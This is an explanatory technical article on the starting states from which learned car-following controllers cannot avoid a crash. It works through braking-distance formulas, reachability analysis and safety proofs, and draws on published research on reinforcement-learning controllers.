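# Safe starting states for learned car-following controllers: when a crash is unavoidable even under full braking

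## Car-following, learned controllers and starting states

Car-following means driving behind another car, speeding up and slowing down as it does, without hitting it. Carmakers have sold systems that do this, called adaptive cruise control, since the 1990s. Researchers now also train neural networks to do it, mostly in simulation, and then try to establish whether they are safe. Safety depends both on the network and on the cars' positions and speeds when it takes over. From some of these starting states, no controller can avoid a crash.

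LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not yet hit the wall, but it will in about 0.07 seconds. Braking at 10 m/s², close to the best a road car can do on dry tarmac, would lower the impact speed only to about 97 km/h.

LaValle's region of inevitable collision contains every state from which the vehicle will hit an obstacle whatever it does. At low speed the region is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it grows quickly with speed because stopping distance does. A car stuck in a blind alley is still outside the region if it can stop before hitting anything. The car-following version is the unavoidable-collision state, from which every action available to the controlled car ends in a crash, given the stated motion of the car ahead. That motion must be stated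 because the same distance and speeds can make a crash unavoidable if the car ahead brakes hard, yet be safe if it keeps driving.

### The task

The controlled car is the follower, and the car directly ahead of it in the same lane is the leader. The gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. The state at any moment consists of the gap and the two cars' speeds. The follower's only action is to choose an acceleration between full braking and full throttle. It cannot steer, so when the gap is closing, it can avoid a crash only by slowing down in time. This makes the problem simpler than it would be in two dimensions, where, as LaValle points out, a robot may swerve around an obstacle and it becomes much harder to work out which states make a crash unavoidable.

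In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference*, Ishihara (2026) puts two cars on a straight road, with the leader driving at a constant speed. Once a second, the controller sets how quickly the following car speeds up or slows down, to a limit of 10 km/h per second. It has 80 seconds to bring the gap into a target range, such as 50 to 55 metres, and must then keep it there until 110 seconds have passed.

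Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe the state with two numbers, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. This is enough because their lead car also holds its speed. If the lead car could brake, both speeds would matter, since each car's stopping distance depends on its own speed. Their controller acts ten times a second and can change the speed difference by up to 100 metres per second every second, around ten times what real brakes can achieve. The set-up is a benchmark for methods of checking controllers, and its distances should not be taken as driving advice.

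### How a controller learns

A learned controller, or policy, is a function that turns the state into an action. Usually it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error, and each trial is an episode: a stretch of simulated driving that ends after a fixed time or when something goes wrong. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) sets out the loop in its standard form, though with camera images as the state. At every time step the policy receives the state and returns an action between −1, maximum braking, and 1, full throttle. The simulator then moves the cars and produces a new state and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

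r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so early rewards weigh more than late ones. In that set-up a collision costs 100 points. Crawling below 0.2 metres per second costs 1, which discourages a policy from avoiding accidents by never moving, and a further term rewards a suitable following distance.

The sizes of the rewards and penalties determine what the policy learns. Kresse and colleagues give up to 10 points a step for gentle driving, subtract 2,000 for a collision, and subtract 800 and end the episode if the follower drops more than 200 metres behind. With their discount factor of 0.99, perfectly gentle driving for ever is worth 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000 points. The penalty for an imminent crash therefore outweighs all the reward a policy could ever collect for gentle driving. They train each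 controller for 200,000 steps, about five and a half hours of simulated driving. After every 2,048 steps, the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, updates the policy to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

After each episode, the simulator resets the cars to a starting state, also called the initial condition, which it picks according to a rule called the starting distribution. A careless rule can easily produce states in which a crash is unavoidable. *An online evolving framework for advancing reinforcement-learning based automated vehicle control* (2020) describes a reset that places the two cars at random less than 100 metres apart, with random speeds between 0 and 32 metres per second. Both cars can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. The description doesn't rule out a follower at 32 metres per second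 with a stationary leader 90 metres ahead. Under full braking, the follower would need 256 metres to stop. Even if the leader pulled away as fast as it could, the follower would gain 128 metres on it before their speeds matched. The policy would crash whatever it did, and it would receive the same penalty as for a crash it could have prevented.

A designer can also train a policy from recorded human driving, either by fitting it to what an expert did or by inferring a reward that would explain the expert's choices. The recordings then determine, at least in part, which situations the policy learns from. If they include only successful drives, they contain no states in which a collision is unavoidable.

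### Four kinds of state

A controller can crash in a test because it drove badly or because no controller could have avoided the crash from that starting state, and a count of crashes does not distinguish the two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, use a braking car to illustrate three classes of state: failures, where the accident has already happened; dead ends, which lead to failure under every policy; and safe states, which are all the others. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, divide the states that some policy could save into those that the current policy does save and those that it does not. Combining the two schemes gives four kinds of state: failures, dead ends, states that the current policy saves, and states that another policy could save but the current one does not.

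| Kind of state | Can any controller still avoid a crash? | Does this controller avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | No, it has happened | No |
| Unavoidable-collision | No | No |
| Avoidable-crash | Yes | No |
| Safe under this controller | Yes | Yes |

Let F be the set of states from which at least one policy avoids a crash, and let F(π) be the set from which a particular policy π avoids one. F(π) lies inside F, and the avoidable-crash states are those in F but not in F(π). Ma and colleagues' definition is a little more general, because it requires the expected total of some cost to stay within a limit. The two definitions are equivalent when a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and the limit is 0.

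A crash counts against the controller only if it was avoidable from the starting state. When a collision is unavoidable, one controller may still do better than another by hitting the leader more slowly.

Training can shrink the set of avoidable-crash states, from which the controller crashes though it could have avoided doing so, but not the set of unavoidable-collision states, which depends on the brakes, how often the controller acts and what the leader does. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The state is distance and speed, and the car can brake at up to 10 m/s². The reward penalises braking, so the ideal policy brakes no more than it has to. After 50 training steps, the policy's first action still left a collision avoidable, but its second took the car into an unavoidable-collision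 state, even though the road just ahead was clear and the crash came only some steps later. After 10,000 training steps, the car's path under the policy stayed out of the unavoidable-collision states altogether.

Avoidable crashes can have causes other than poor training. Yang and colleagues also tested a planner with no learning, which at every step computes the braking that best meets its objective over a fixed number of steps ahead. With a horizon of five steps, or half a second, it delayed braking because nothing in the next half second required any. By the fourth step it was braking as hard as it could, but that was too late. With such short horizons, some of the planner's crashes began in states from which full braking throughout would have stopped the car in time.

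The opposite mistake is to treat a state as hopeless because one weak controller crashes from it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, decides that they are very dangerous, and stops practising on them. A safety estimate based on a half-trained policy's record will mark many states as hopeless even though a better driver could avoid a crash. Their remedy is to judge each state by a second policy, trained only to avoid accidents. How much this helps depends on how good the second policy is. Proving that every controller must crash from a state takes a calculation, because a crash only proves that one controller failed.

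Showing that a crash was avoidable is easier, because one successful run from the same start is enough. Ishihara built 625 driving problems by combining speeds, gaps and target ranges, and removed 45 as impossible or very hard. He then drove one successful run by hand for each of the remaining 580, so none of them starts in an unavoidable-collision state and any crash is due to the controller. Across 20 training runs, the learned controllers crashed on an average of 10.5 of these problems, mostly where the follower started 50 km/h faster than the leader. The best run of an earlier method solved all 580.

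In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) reached the same conclusion about a network trained for highway driving. They found 538 starting situations from which it crashed in simulation, and braking would have prevented every crash.

### Which starting states to permit

Any claim that a controller is safe applies to some set of permitted starting states, even if nobody has written the set down. If the set includes a single state from which a collision is unavoidable, no controller can be safe from every permitted start, no matter how large its network is or how long it is trained. Ma and colleagues therefore require safety only from permitted states where some policy can avoid a collision.

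Setting a target for the average crash rate does not solve the problem. If 3% of the starts in a test are unavoidable-collision states, no controller can bring the crash rate below 3%, and if one crashes in 5% of episodes, only the other two percentage points are attributable to the controller. An average also hides which starts go wrong. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach goals among obstacles, with a limit of 10% on the rate of dangerous actions. One standard method, which applies the limit to the average over all starts, achieved an average of 9.8%, but the car still exceeded the limit in 47 of 100 test episodes.

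Researchers who want to guarantee safety therefore restrict the starting states first. Prebet and colleagues prove their theorem under a condition on the initial gap and speeds, explaining that where a crash is unavoidable, "no controller can guarantee safety". Kresse and colleagues place all the starting states for their safety check outside the region where a crash is unavoidable, while still covering about 96% of the safe states in the range they study.

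Ishihara's rougher rule removes every start in which the follower is at least 70 km/h faster than the leader, or at least 50 km/h faster if the gap is 30 metres or less. Some of these starts are survivable. With a gap of 90 metres and a speed difference of 70 km/h, full braking removes the difference in seven seconds, during which the follower gains roughly 68 metres, so the cars never touch. Discarding survivable starts makes the controller look better than it is, because they are among the hardest it could be expected to handle.

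Even an exact restriction on starting states ensures only that a safe controller is possible, not that a trained controller is safe. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, checked them from starting states where full braking could always prevent a crash, and had to repair all five.

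## Braking distances: when a crash can no longer be avoided

A designer must identify the states in which a collision is unavoidable before excluding them from training or proving that a controller is safe when it starts in any of the remaining states. For two cars in one lane, this requires only the gap, the two speeds and the strength of the brakes. The simplest calculation assumes that the brakes act instantly, that each car slows at a constant rate until it stops, and that neither car steers. Delays, weak brakes and swerving change which states make a collision unavoidable, but the reasoning stays much the same.

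Only full braking needs checking to tell whether a crash is unavoidable. Braking fully from the start keeps the follower at least as far back at every later moment as any other action would. If the follower still hits the leader, every other action ends in a crash too.

### Three leaders, three distances

Suppose the leader has stopped, perhaps at the end of a queue. A follower that drives at speed v and brakes at rate b comes to rest after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it needs a gap of

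v²/2b

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, stops after 3.75 seconds and 56.25 metres. If the gap is any smaller, the crash is unavoidable. The distance grows with the square of speed because a faster car brakes for longer and also covers more ground each second. At 15 m/s, it would stop in about 14 metres, a quarter of the distance.

Now let the leader drive on at a constant speed u of 20 m/s. The follower no longer has to stop. It only has to get rid of the speed difference, and the gap it needs is

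(v − u)²/2b

Here the speed difference is 10 m/s, which full braking removes in 1.25 seconds. In that time the follower gains 6.25 metres on the leader, and then it stops gaining. The boundary drops from 56.25 metres to 6.25 metres because the leader keeps moving forward.

A leader that brakes fully clears much less of it. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the leader stops after 25 metres and the follower after 56.25, so the gap must cover the difference:

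(v² − u²)/2b = 31.25 metres

For the first 2.5 seconds both cars slow at the same rate, so the speed difference stays at 10 m/s and the follower gains 25 metres on the leader. The leader has then stopped, but the follower is still moving at 10 m/s and needs another 6.25 metres to stop.

Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, prove that this distance is necessary and sufficient when the two vehicles have equal brakes. They study small electric pods that merge on rails, and add a minimum spacing that the pods must keep even at rest. Their proof uses the fact that equal brakes keep the speed difference from changing sign during the stop. A faster follower therefore gains on the leader until both have stopped, which is when the gap is smallest.

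Because v² − u² equals (v − u)(v + u), the follower needs (v + u)/(v − u) times as much distance when the leader brakes fully as when it holds its speed. This factor is five in the example, and it grows as the two speeds get closer. A follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at 28 m/s needs 0.25 metres if the leader holds its speed but 7.25 metres if the leader brakes fully.

### Unavoidable, or only not guaranteed safe

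The follower is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes fully from the start, and the leader is travelling at 20 m/s. Three starting gaps give the following outcomes.

| Starting gap | Leader holds its speed | Leader brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Crash after 0.7 s | Crash after 0.5 s |
| 20 m | Gap shrinks to 13.75 m | Crash after 2 s |
| 40 m | Gap shrinks to 33.75 m | Gap shrinks to 8.75 m |

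The 20-metre gap is not an unavoidable-collision state if the leader holds its speed, but it lies outside the guaranteed-safe set, which contains only the states from which the follower can avoid a crash whatever the leader does within its limits. For a leader that cannot reverse, full braking is the worst case because no other action would put it further back at any moment. The guaranteed-safe set therefore begins at 31.25 metres. Between 6.25 and 31.25 metres, whether the follower can avoid a crash depends on how hard the leader brakes. From 20 metres, the follower can avoid one if the leader brakes at up to about 5.5 m/s².

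A follower in this middle band can often leave it quickly. If it starts 20 metres back and brakes fully while the leader holds its speed, then after 0.56 seconds it is travelling at 25.5 m/s with a gap of 15.6 metres. It could now stop in time even if the leader braked as hard as possible, because the gap it needs to avoid a crash has shrunk faster than the actual gap.

If the leader is assumed to brake fully, a 20-metre gap is also an unavoidable-collision state. It is a mistake to calculate the distance for a fully braking leader and then claim that a crash is unavoidable at every shorter gap, regardless of what the leader actually does.

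*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated traffic to cause crashes that self-driving software could have avoided. To exclude hopeless situations, it calculates the gap needed to prevent a collision when both cars brake fully, and describes a collision as unavoidable by braking if the actual gap is shorter. It assumes that the tested car can brake at 3 m/s² and the others at 4 m/s². A tested car travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s then needs a gap of 100 metres if the leader brakes fully, but under 17 metres if the leader holds its speed. At 60 metres, the test would classify a collision as unavoidable by braking, although behind a steady leader the follower could slow to the same speed with 43 metres still between them. This filter can therefore discard some of the avoidable crashes that the program is meant to find.

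*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that sets a safe distance for a leader that may brake as hard as it can. The paper calls any shorter gap "dangerous", which is a better word because it leaves open whether a crash will follow.

Traffic law also uses the stricter boundary. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop. Germany has a similar rule. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a safety check for driving decisions made by a language model, formulates the required distance as the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's, plus the distance the follower covers before it reacts. A driver can break such a rule for hours without being in an unavoidable-collision state.

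The two boundaries serve different purposes for a learned controller. A proof that holds against every leader can only cover starting gaps above 31.25 metres. Removing all smaller gaps from training would also remove the 20-metre start, where a good controller can usually avoid a crash.

### When the follower has the better brakes

Comparing the two cars' stopping positions works when both brake equally hard. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) uses this comparison to restrict the actions of a learned highway-driving controller, keeping both the current gap and the gap after a full stop above a safety margin. It assumes the same maximum braking for both cars. If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the comparison can miss a crash.

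Comparing stopping distances can suggest that a follower needs no gap when it does. For example, a follower travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 56.25 metres, while a leader travelling at 25 m/s and braking at only 4 m/s², as a heavily loaded lorry might, stops in 78.1 metres. The follower still needs a gap because it is 5 m/s faster when the braking begins, and it gains on the leader until its stronger braking has removed that difference.

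Write b for the follower's braking, c for the leader's and g for the starting gap. While both cars are moving, the gap after t seconds is

g − (v − u)t + ½(b − c)t²

It is smallest when the two speeds are equal, after (v − u)/(b − c) seconds. Here that is 1.25 seconds, with both cars at 20 m/s. By then the follower has gained

(v − u)²/2(b − c) = 3.125 metres

and that is the gap it needs. If it starts two metres back, it hits the leader after half a second. The stopping positions give no sign of this. In the equations, the follower passes into the leader at 0.5 seconds, drops out behind it again at 2 seconds and comes to rest almost 24 metres back.

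While modelling the braking manoeuvre, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that cars starting at the original Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance could overlap partway through braking and separate again before the end. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had argued that the cars must be closest either at the start or when both have stopped.

Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, works out when the original argument holds. At every moment, the follower projects what would happen if the leader braked to a stop and the follower responded after a reaction time. Each car's projected speed stays constant or falls until it reaches zero. The gap shrinks while the follower is faster than the leader and grows while it is slower. The smallest gap can therefore come midway only if the follower starts faster than the leader,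 or becomes faster than the leader during the reaction time, and then becomes slower than the leader before the cars stop.

That second crossing can't happen if the follower brakes no harder than the leader, or if it brakes harder but stops no earlier. In both cases, the smallest gap comes at the start or the end. Jin's lemma also covers a follower that starts slower than the leader and stays no faster through its reaction time, since the gap then only grows. The comparison fails when the follower brakes harder, starts at least as fast and stops first. If the follower has a reaction time, it may start slower but be faster by the time it brakes, because the leader has already been slowing down. Whether the midway gap is the smallest in that case depends on the specific values.

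For a follower that reacts instantly, the closest-approach formula therefore applies under three conditions:

- The follower is faster at the start: v > u.
- It brakes harder: b > c.
- It stops sooner: v/b < u/c.

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, reached the same conditions with a computer-checked proof. They divide the cases by where the follower would stop. If it stops short of the leader's present position, there is no crash. If it would stop at or beyond the leader's final position, a crash is certain. Between those two points, a crash happens only if all three conditions hold and the gap is no larger than the closest-approach distance. They had to find the argument by hand because the full seven-variable problem appeared too complex for an automatic method. The proof files of the same title (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026) also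 cover a follower with a reaction time.

The third condition is easy to forget, but without it the closest-approach formula can greatly overestimate the distance needed. In the earlier example, the follower travels at 30 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 7, the leader stops first, so comparing stopping positions gives the correct distance, 27.7 metres. The closest-approach formula gives 50 metres. In that formula, the cars keep decelerating after they stop, so their speeds become equal only after ten seconds, when both are reversing at 50 m/s. As the leader's braking approaches 8 m/s², the formula's answer grows without limit, while the correct distance rises only to 31.25 metres.

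Of the two distances, the closest-approach distance is always at least as large when the follower brakes harder, as Rizaldi and colleagues prove. The two are equal only if both cars stop at the same moment. Koopman and colleagues apply their correction whenever the follower is faster after its response time and has better brakes, and then take the larger distance. Ruan and colleagues also take the larger distance. They write that either may be larger when the follower is faster and brakes harder, but their own expression for the difference simplifies to minus a square, which is never positive. So for a faster follower with better brakes, taking the larger distance always selects the closest-approach formula, even where it doesn't apply.

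For Koopman and colleagues, this mistake errs on the side of caution, because it only makes the car keep a longer distance than it needs. In a test for unavoidable collisions, it would wrongly classify a collision as unavoidable in states where the follower can still escape. Ruan and colleagues' settings limit the problem because their tested car has weaker brakes than the others, so the mistake can't arise when that car is the follower.

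The case that Jin's lemma identifies arises with his own controller. He assumes that the follower can brake at least as hard as the leader, but one step of his proof that the spacing never falls below a minimum assumes the reverse. Both assumptions hold only if the two vehicles can brake equally hard. For example, a follower might start exactly at the minimum spacing, travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and brakes of 8 m/s² against the leader's 4 m/s². Jin's test permits this start because the follower would stop well short of the leader's final position. But the spacing is already shrinking at 5 m/s, so it immediately falls below the minimum.

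### Why a fixed time does not trace the boundary

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which at 30 m/s means 60 metres. This is more than enough in the main example, where the guaranteed-safe set begins at 31.25 metres, or 1.04 seconds. The example's 20-metre gap is only 0.67 seconds. But the two-second distance is proportional to the follower's speed alone, while the gap needed for braking depends on both cars' speeds and quadruples when both double.

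Time-to-collision, another common measure, is the gap divided by the speed difference, which gives the time until impact if neither car changes speed. Researchers treat a situation as a conflict when this time falls below some threshold. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) lists 1.25, 1.5 and 4 seconds as thresholds in use. The table below compares the two rules with the boundaries for instant braking at 8 m/s² by both cars.

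| Follower and leader speeds | Crash unavoidable below, if the leader holds its speed | Guaranteed safe above | Two-second gap | Gap at a time-to-collision of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 60 m | None |
| 30 and 20 m/s | 6.25 m | 31.25 m | 60 m | 15 m |
| 30 and 0 m/s | 56.25 m | 56.25 m | 60 m | 45 m |
| 40 and 10 m/s | 56.25 m | 93.75 m | 80 m | 45 m |
| 40 and 0 m/s | 100 m | 100 m | 80 m | 60 m |

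When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the two-second rule requires a gap of 60 metres and the formula requires none. This difference is reasonable because the rule mainly allows for the driver's reaction time, which the formula sets to zero. The rule fails more seriously at speeds above 4b (32 m/s with these brakes), where the distance a car travels in two seconds is shorter than its stopping distance. A car that approaches a stationary queue at 40 m/s with a gap of 80 metres obeys the rule but can't avoid a crash.

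A time-to-collision threshold goes wrong in a different way. Dividing the needed gap by the speed difference gives a boundary of (v − u)/2b seconds for a leader that holds its speed and (v + u)/2b seconds for one that brakes fully, so both boundaries vary with the cars' speeds. In the main example they are 0.6 and 3.1 seconds. A threshold of 1.5 seconds therefore flags states where the follower can still easily avoid a steady leader, but misses many states that are not guaranteed safe. If a car at 40 m/s is 70 metres from a stationary queue, the time-to-collision is 1.75 seconds, which the threshold classes as safe, but even under full braking the car would hit the queue at about 22 m/s.

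Raising the threshold doesn't solve this problem. When a follower at 40 m/s is behind a leader at 30 m/s, a gap of 40 metres meets a four-second threshold, but the follower needs 43.75 metres to avoid a crash if the leader brakes fully. For the stationary queue, the same threshold requires 160 metres, although 100 would be enough.

Laughter measured how often time-to-collision misses this kind of exposure in real traffic, using 745,540 moments of car-following recorded from the air on an expressway in Nanjing. For each moment, it calculated whether the cars would crash if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower carried on for one second before braking equally hard. Of the moments that time-to-collision classed as safe, 14.4% led to a projected crash with a threshold of 1.25 seconds, and 13.6% with a threshold of four seconds. A crash was still avoidable in these moments as the traffic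 actually moved, but the follower depended on the leader not braking hard.

In 51% of the moments, the follower was no faster than the leader, so time-to-collision was infinite. Yet 7.6% of these moments led to a projected crash, all because of the one-second reaction delay. With equal brakes and an instant reaction, none would have, because a follower that is no faster than the leader never closes the gap while both brake.

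Fixed time gaps also help keep a line of automated vehicles moving smoothly at a shared speed, a use these comparisons leave out. Barkai and colleagues want to retain this, but their pods may merge at a third of the speed of the traffic behind them, and a constant time gap does not guarantee safety at such a speed difference. They therefore add the braking term (v² − u²)/2b to the distance set by the time gap. The term is zero when the speeds match, so the pod follows at the usual distance. If a slow pod merges ahead, the target distance immediately grows by the amount needed to stop behind it.

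## How reachability analysis finds the unavoidable-collision states

The braking formulas work because full braking is always the follower's best way to avoid a crash. A vehicle that can also swerve has no single best manoeuvre, so robotics researchers needed a more general way to calculate the states from which every manoeuvre leads to a crash.

Fraichard and Asama introduced the robotics term for these states in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). Their definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles. They applied it to a robot that has limited sensors and only partly knows its surroundings. The robot has to plan its path so that it can still avoid any obstacle that appears unexpectedly.

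Many navigation systems check only whether the robot and an obstacle overlap, so they miss unavoidable-collision states. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that when the obstacle is moving, these states also depend on the relative motion, so a robot may be in one while still a considerable distance from the obstacle.

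Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, finds the same boundary by defining the safe states. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure for all time. Once the system leaves the kernel, it will fail within a finite time. If failure means a crash, every state outside the kernel is either a crash or an unavoidable-collision state. The kernel is also the largest crash-free controlled invariant set, meaning a set that the system can stay inside forever with the right actions.

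### Working backwards from the crash

Reachability analysis starts with the states in which the cars have already crashed. It then adds every state from which all the available actions lead into that set within one time step. It repeats this step with the enlarged set until there are no new states to add.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a follower approaches a stopped car and chooses its acceleration once a second, with maximum braking of 5 m/s². One second of full braking lowers its speed by 5 m/s. The follower travels 17.5 metres in that second if it starts at 20 m/s, 12.5 metres from 15 m/s, 7.5 metres from 10 m/s and 2.5 metres from 5 m/s. A gap of zero counts as a crash. The table gives the largest gap at each speed for which a crash is unavoidable.

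| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0 m | 7.5 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 15 m/s | 0 m | 12.5 m | 20 m | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 0 m | 17.5 m | 30 m | 37.5 m | 40 m |

At 10 m/s, round 1 adds every gap up to 7.5 metres to the set, because the follower covers that distance in a second even under full braking. Round 2 adds the gaps up to 10 metres, because a second of full braking from 10 metres leaves the follower 2.5 metres back at 5 m/s, a state that round 1 already added. A fifth round adds nothing. The final distances of 2.5, 10, 22.5 and 40 metres equal the stopping distances given by the braking formula, v²/2b.

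Each round extends the check by one second. At 20 m/s with a 35-metre gap, the follower can avoid a crash for the next two seconds but not the third, so the state enters the set only in round 3. A controller that plans two seconds ahead would not detect the crash. The short-horizon planner in Yang and colleagues' braking test braked too late for this reason.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) starts instead with all pairs of a state and an action that do not fail at once, and removes every pair that leads out of the current set of states. It then removes the states that have no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The remaining states form the viability kernel, and the remaining pairs list the actions that keep the system inside it. In the example, a follower at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 metres is in the kernel, but it must not hold its speed, because after a second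 it would be two metres from the obstacle and still travelling at 10 m/s.

When the leader is moving, the rule for adding states depends on whether its motion is known in advance. If it is, the calculation adds a state when every follower action leads into the set, and the result is the unavoidable-collision states for that leader motion. If the leader may do anything within its limits, the calculation adds a state when, for every follower action, some leader response leads into the set. The result is every state outside the guaranteed-safe set. The calculation also has to check the whole of each time step, because the gap may be smallest partway through.

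*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats such problems as a game between Angel, who makes the controller's choices, and Demon, who makes the environment's. A state belongs to Angel's winning region if she can reach her goal whatever Demon does.

Engineers can also calculate forwards, from the present state to everywhere the two cars might go. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) compares the two directions for a robot car and a car with a human driver. The forward calculation assumes that the robot car fixes its actions in advance, which makes it overly conservative, because a real car would react to the other driver. The backward calculation allows for such reactions. It takes more computing, but engineers can do it before the drive and store the result.

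### The value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability carries out the backward calculation in continuous time. It computes a value function V, which gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. V is the smallest gap that will ever occur if the follower acts to maximize that gap and the leader acts to minimize it. The follower can avoid a crash if V is positive, but the leader can force one if V is zero or less. The boundary of the guaranteed-safe set is where V equals zero.

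In the earlier example, the follower travels at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². A gap of 20 metres then has a value of −11.25 metres, which means the cars would overlap by 11.25 metres if they could pass through each other.

A solver works backwards from the end of a chosen period. With no time left, V is simply the present gap. For earlier times, Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give the equation

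min{∂V/∂t + H, gap − V} = 0

where H is the rate at which V changes as the cars move, with the follower choosing its action to raise that rate and the leader choosing its own to lower it. Neither term in the brackets may be negative, and at least one must be zero. The second term keeps V from exceeding the present gap, which is one of the gaps that the minimum covers. When the smallest gap still lies ahead, the first term is zero, so V stays constant as long as both cars play their best. Over a long enough period V stops depending on the time left, and ∂V/∂t disappears.

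For a stopped leader, the solution is V = g − v²/(2b), the gap minus the stopping distance. At speed v, the gap shrinks by v metres per second. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so V doesn't change. If the follower brakes more gently, its stopping distance shrinks more slowly and V falls. Full braking is therefore the best action, and H is zero, as the equation requires.

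### A proof from a constant quantity

Because V stays constant under full braking, one can prove where the boundary lies without a solver. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) considers a follower behind a leader that holds its speed. Its condition for a safe start is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², where p is the relative position (here, the gap), v is the relative speed (negative while the gap is closing), and B is the strongest braking relative to the leader.

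While the follower brakes fully, p changes at rate v and v changes at rate B. The quantity 2Bp − v² therefore changes at rate

2Bv − 2vB = 0

and stays constant. When the follower has slowed to the leader's speed, v is zero and only 2Bp is left. If the constant is positive, the gap is still positive at that moment, which is when it is smallest. If the constant is negative, the gap would have to be negative by then, so the cars must already have collided.

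The argument also covers weaker braking and acceleration. If v changes at a rate r below B, the quantity changes at rate 2v(B − r), which is negative while the gap is closing. No action can raise the quantity during that time, so once it is negative, a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader at a steady 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². With a 20-metre gap, the quantity is 320 − 100 = 220, and dividing by 2B gives the smallest future gap under full braking, 13.75 metres. With a 5-metre gap, the quantity is 80 − 100 = −20, so the cars crash.

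The condition is slightly wrong in two cases. When 2Bp equals v² and the gap is closing, the cars touch just as their speeds become equal, so ruling out all contact requires a strict inequality. Squaring v also removes its sign, so the condition rejects some harmless states in which the leader is pulling away. For example, if B is 8 m/s², the gap is one metre and the leader is 5 m/s faster than the follower, then 2Bp is 16 and v² is 25, so the state fails the test even though the gap is growing.

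Teuber and colleagues' controller acts only at intervals of up to T seconds, so they also need a rule for actions other than full braking. The controller may hold its speed if 2B(p + vT) > v². This ensures that full braking will still be enough to avoid a crash at the next decision, when the gap will have changed by vT. The proof holds for trips of any length.

An attempted proof can also reveal which starting states are safe. In *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012), Platzer starts from the claim that cars in different positions never crash if they all brake equally hard. The claim is false for some starting speeds and distances, and the derivation shows what condition these must satisfy for braking to prevent a crash.

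### FollowerStopper

A formula is harder to find when the follower uses a practical controller instead of braking as hard as it can. Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, solved the equation numerically for FollowerStopper, a controller designed to smooth out stop-and-go waves in traffic. It had never run above 8 m/s in a physical experiment, and they wanted to know whether it would be safe at motorway speeds.

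FollowerStopper divides the distance behind the leader into four zones. The commanded speed is zero in the nearest zone, rises to the leader's speed across the second, rises from there to a chosen cruising speed across the third, and stays at the cruising speed in the fourth. When the gap is closing, the zones extend further back by an amount that grows with the square of the closing speed, as in the braking formulas.

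The analysis uses three state variables: the gap, the speed difference and the follower's speed. The leader may have any acceleration within bounds that Chou and colleagues estimated from recorded driving. Neither car can reverse, and the follower's speed approaches the commanded speed with a lag. The formula still optimizes over the follower's actions, but this has no effect because FollowerStopper determines them all.

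The computed safe set F(π) is specific to this controller and smaller than the set F, so another controller might avoid a crash from a state outside F(π).

Chou and colleagues compared the set with more than 1,100 miles of human driving that one driver recorded over more than 180 trips, at speeds up to 30 m/s. Every recorded state lay inside the set, so according to the model, FollowerStopper could have taken over at any of those moments and avoided a collision. Chou and colleagues ran the controller only in simulation, behind leaders whose movements they had recorded.

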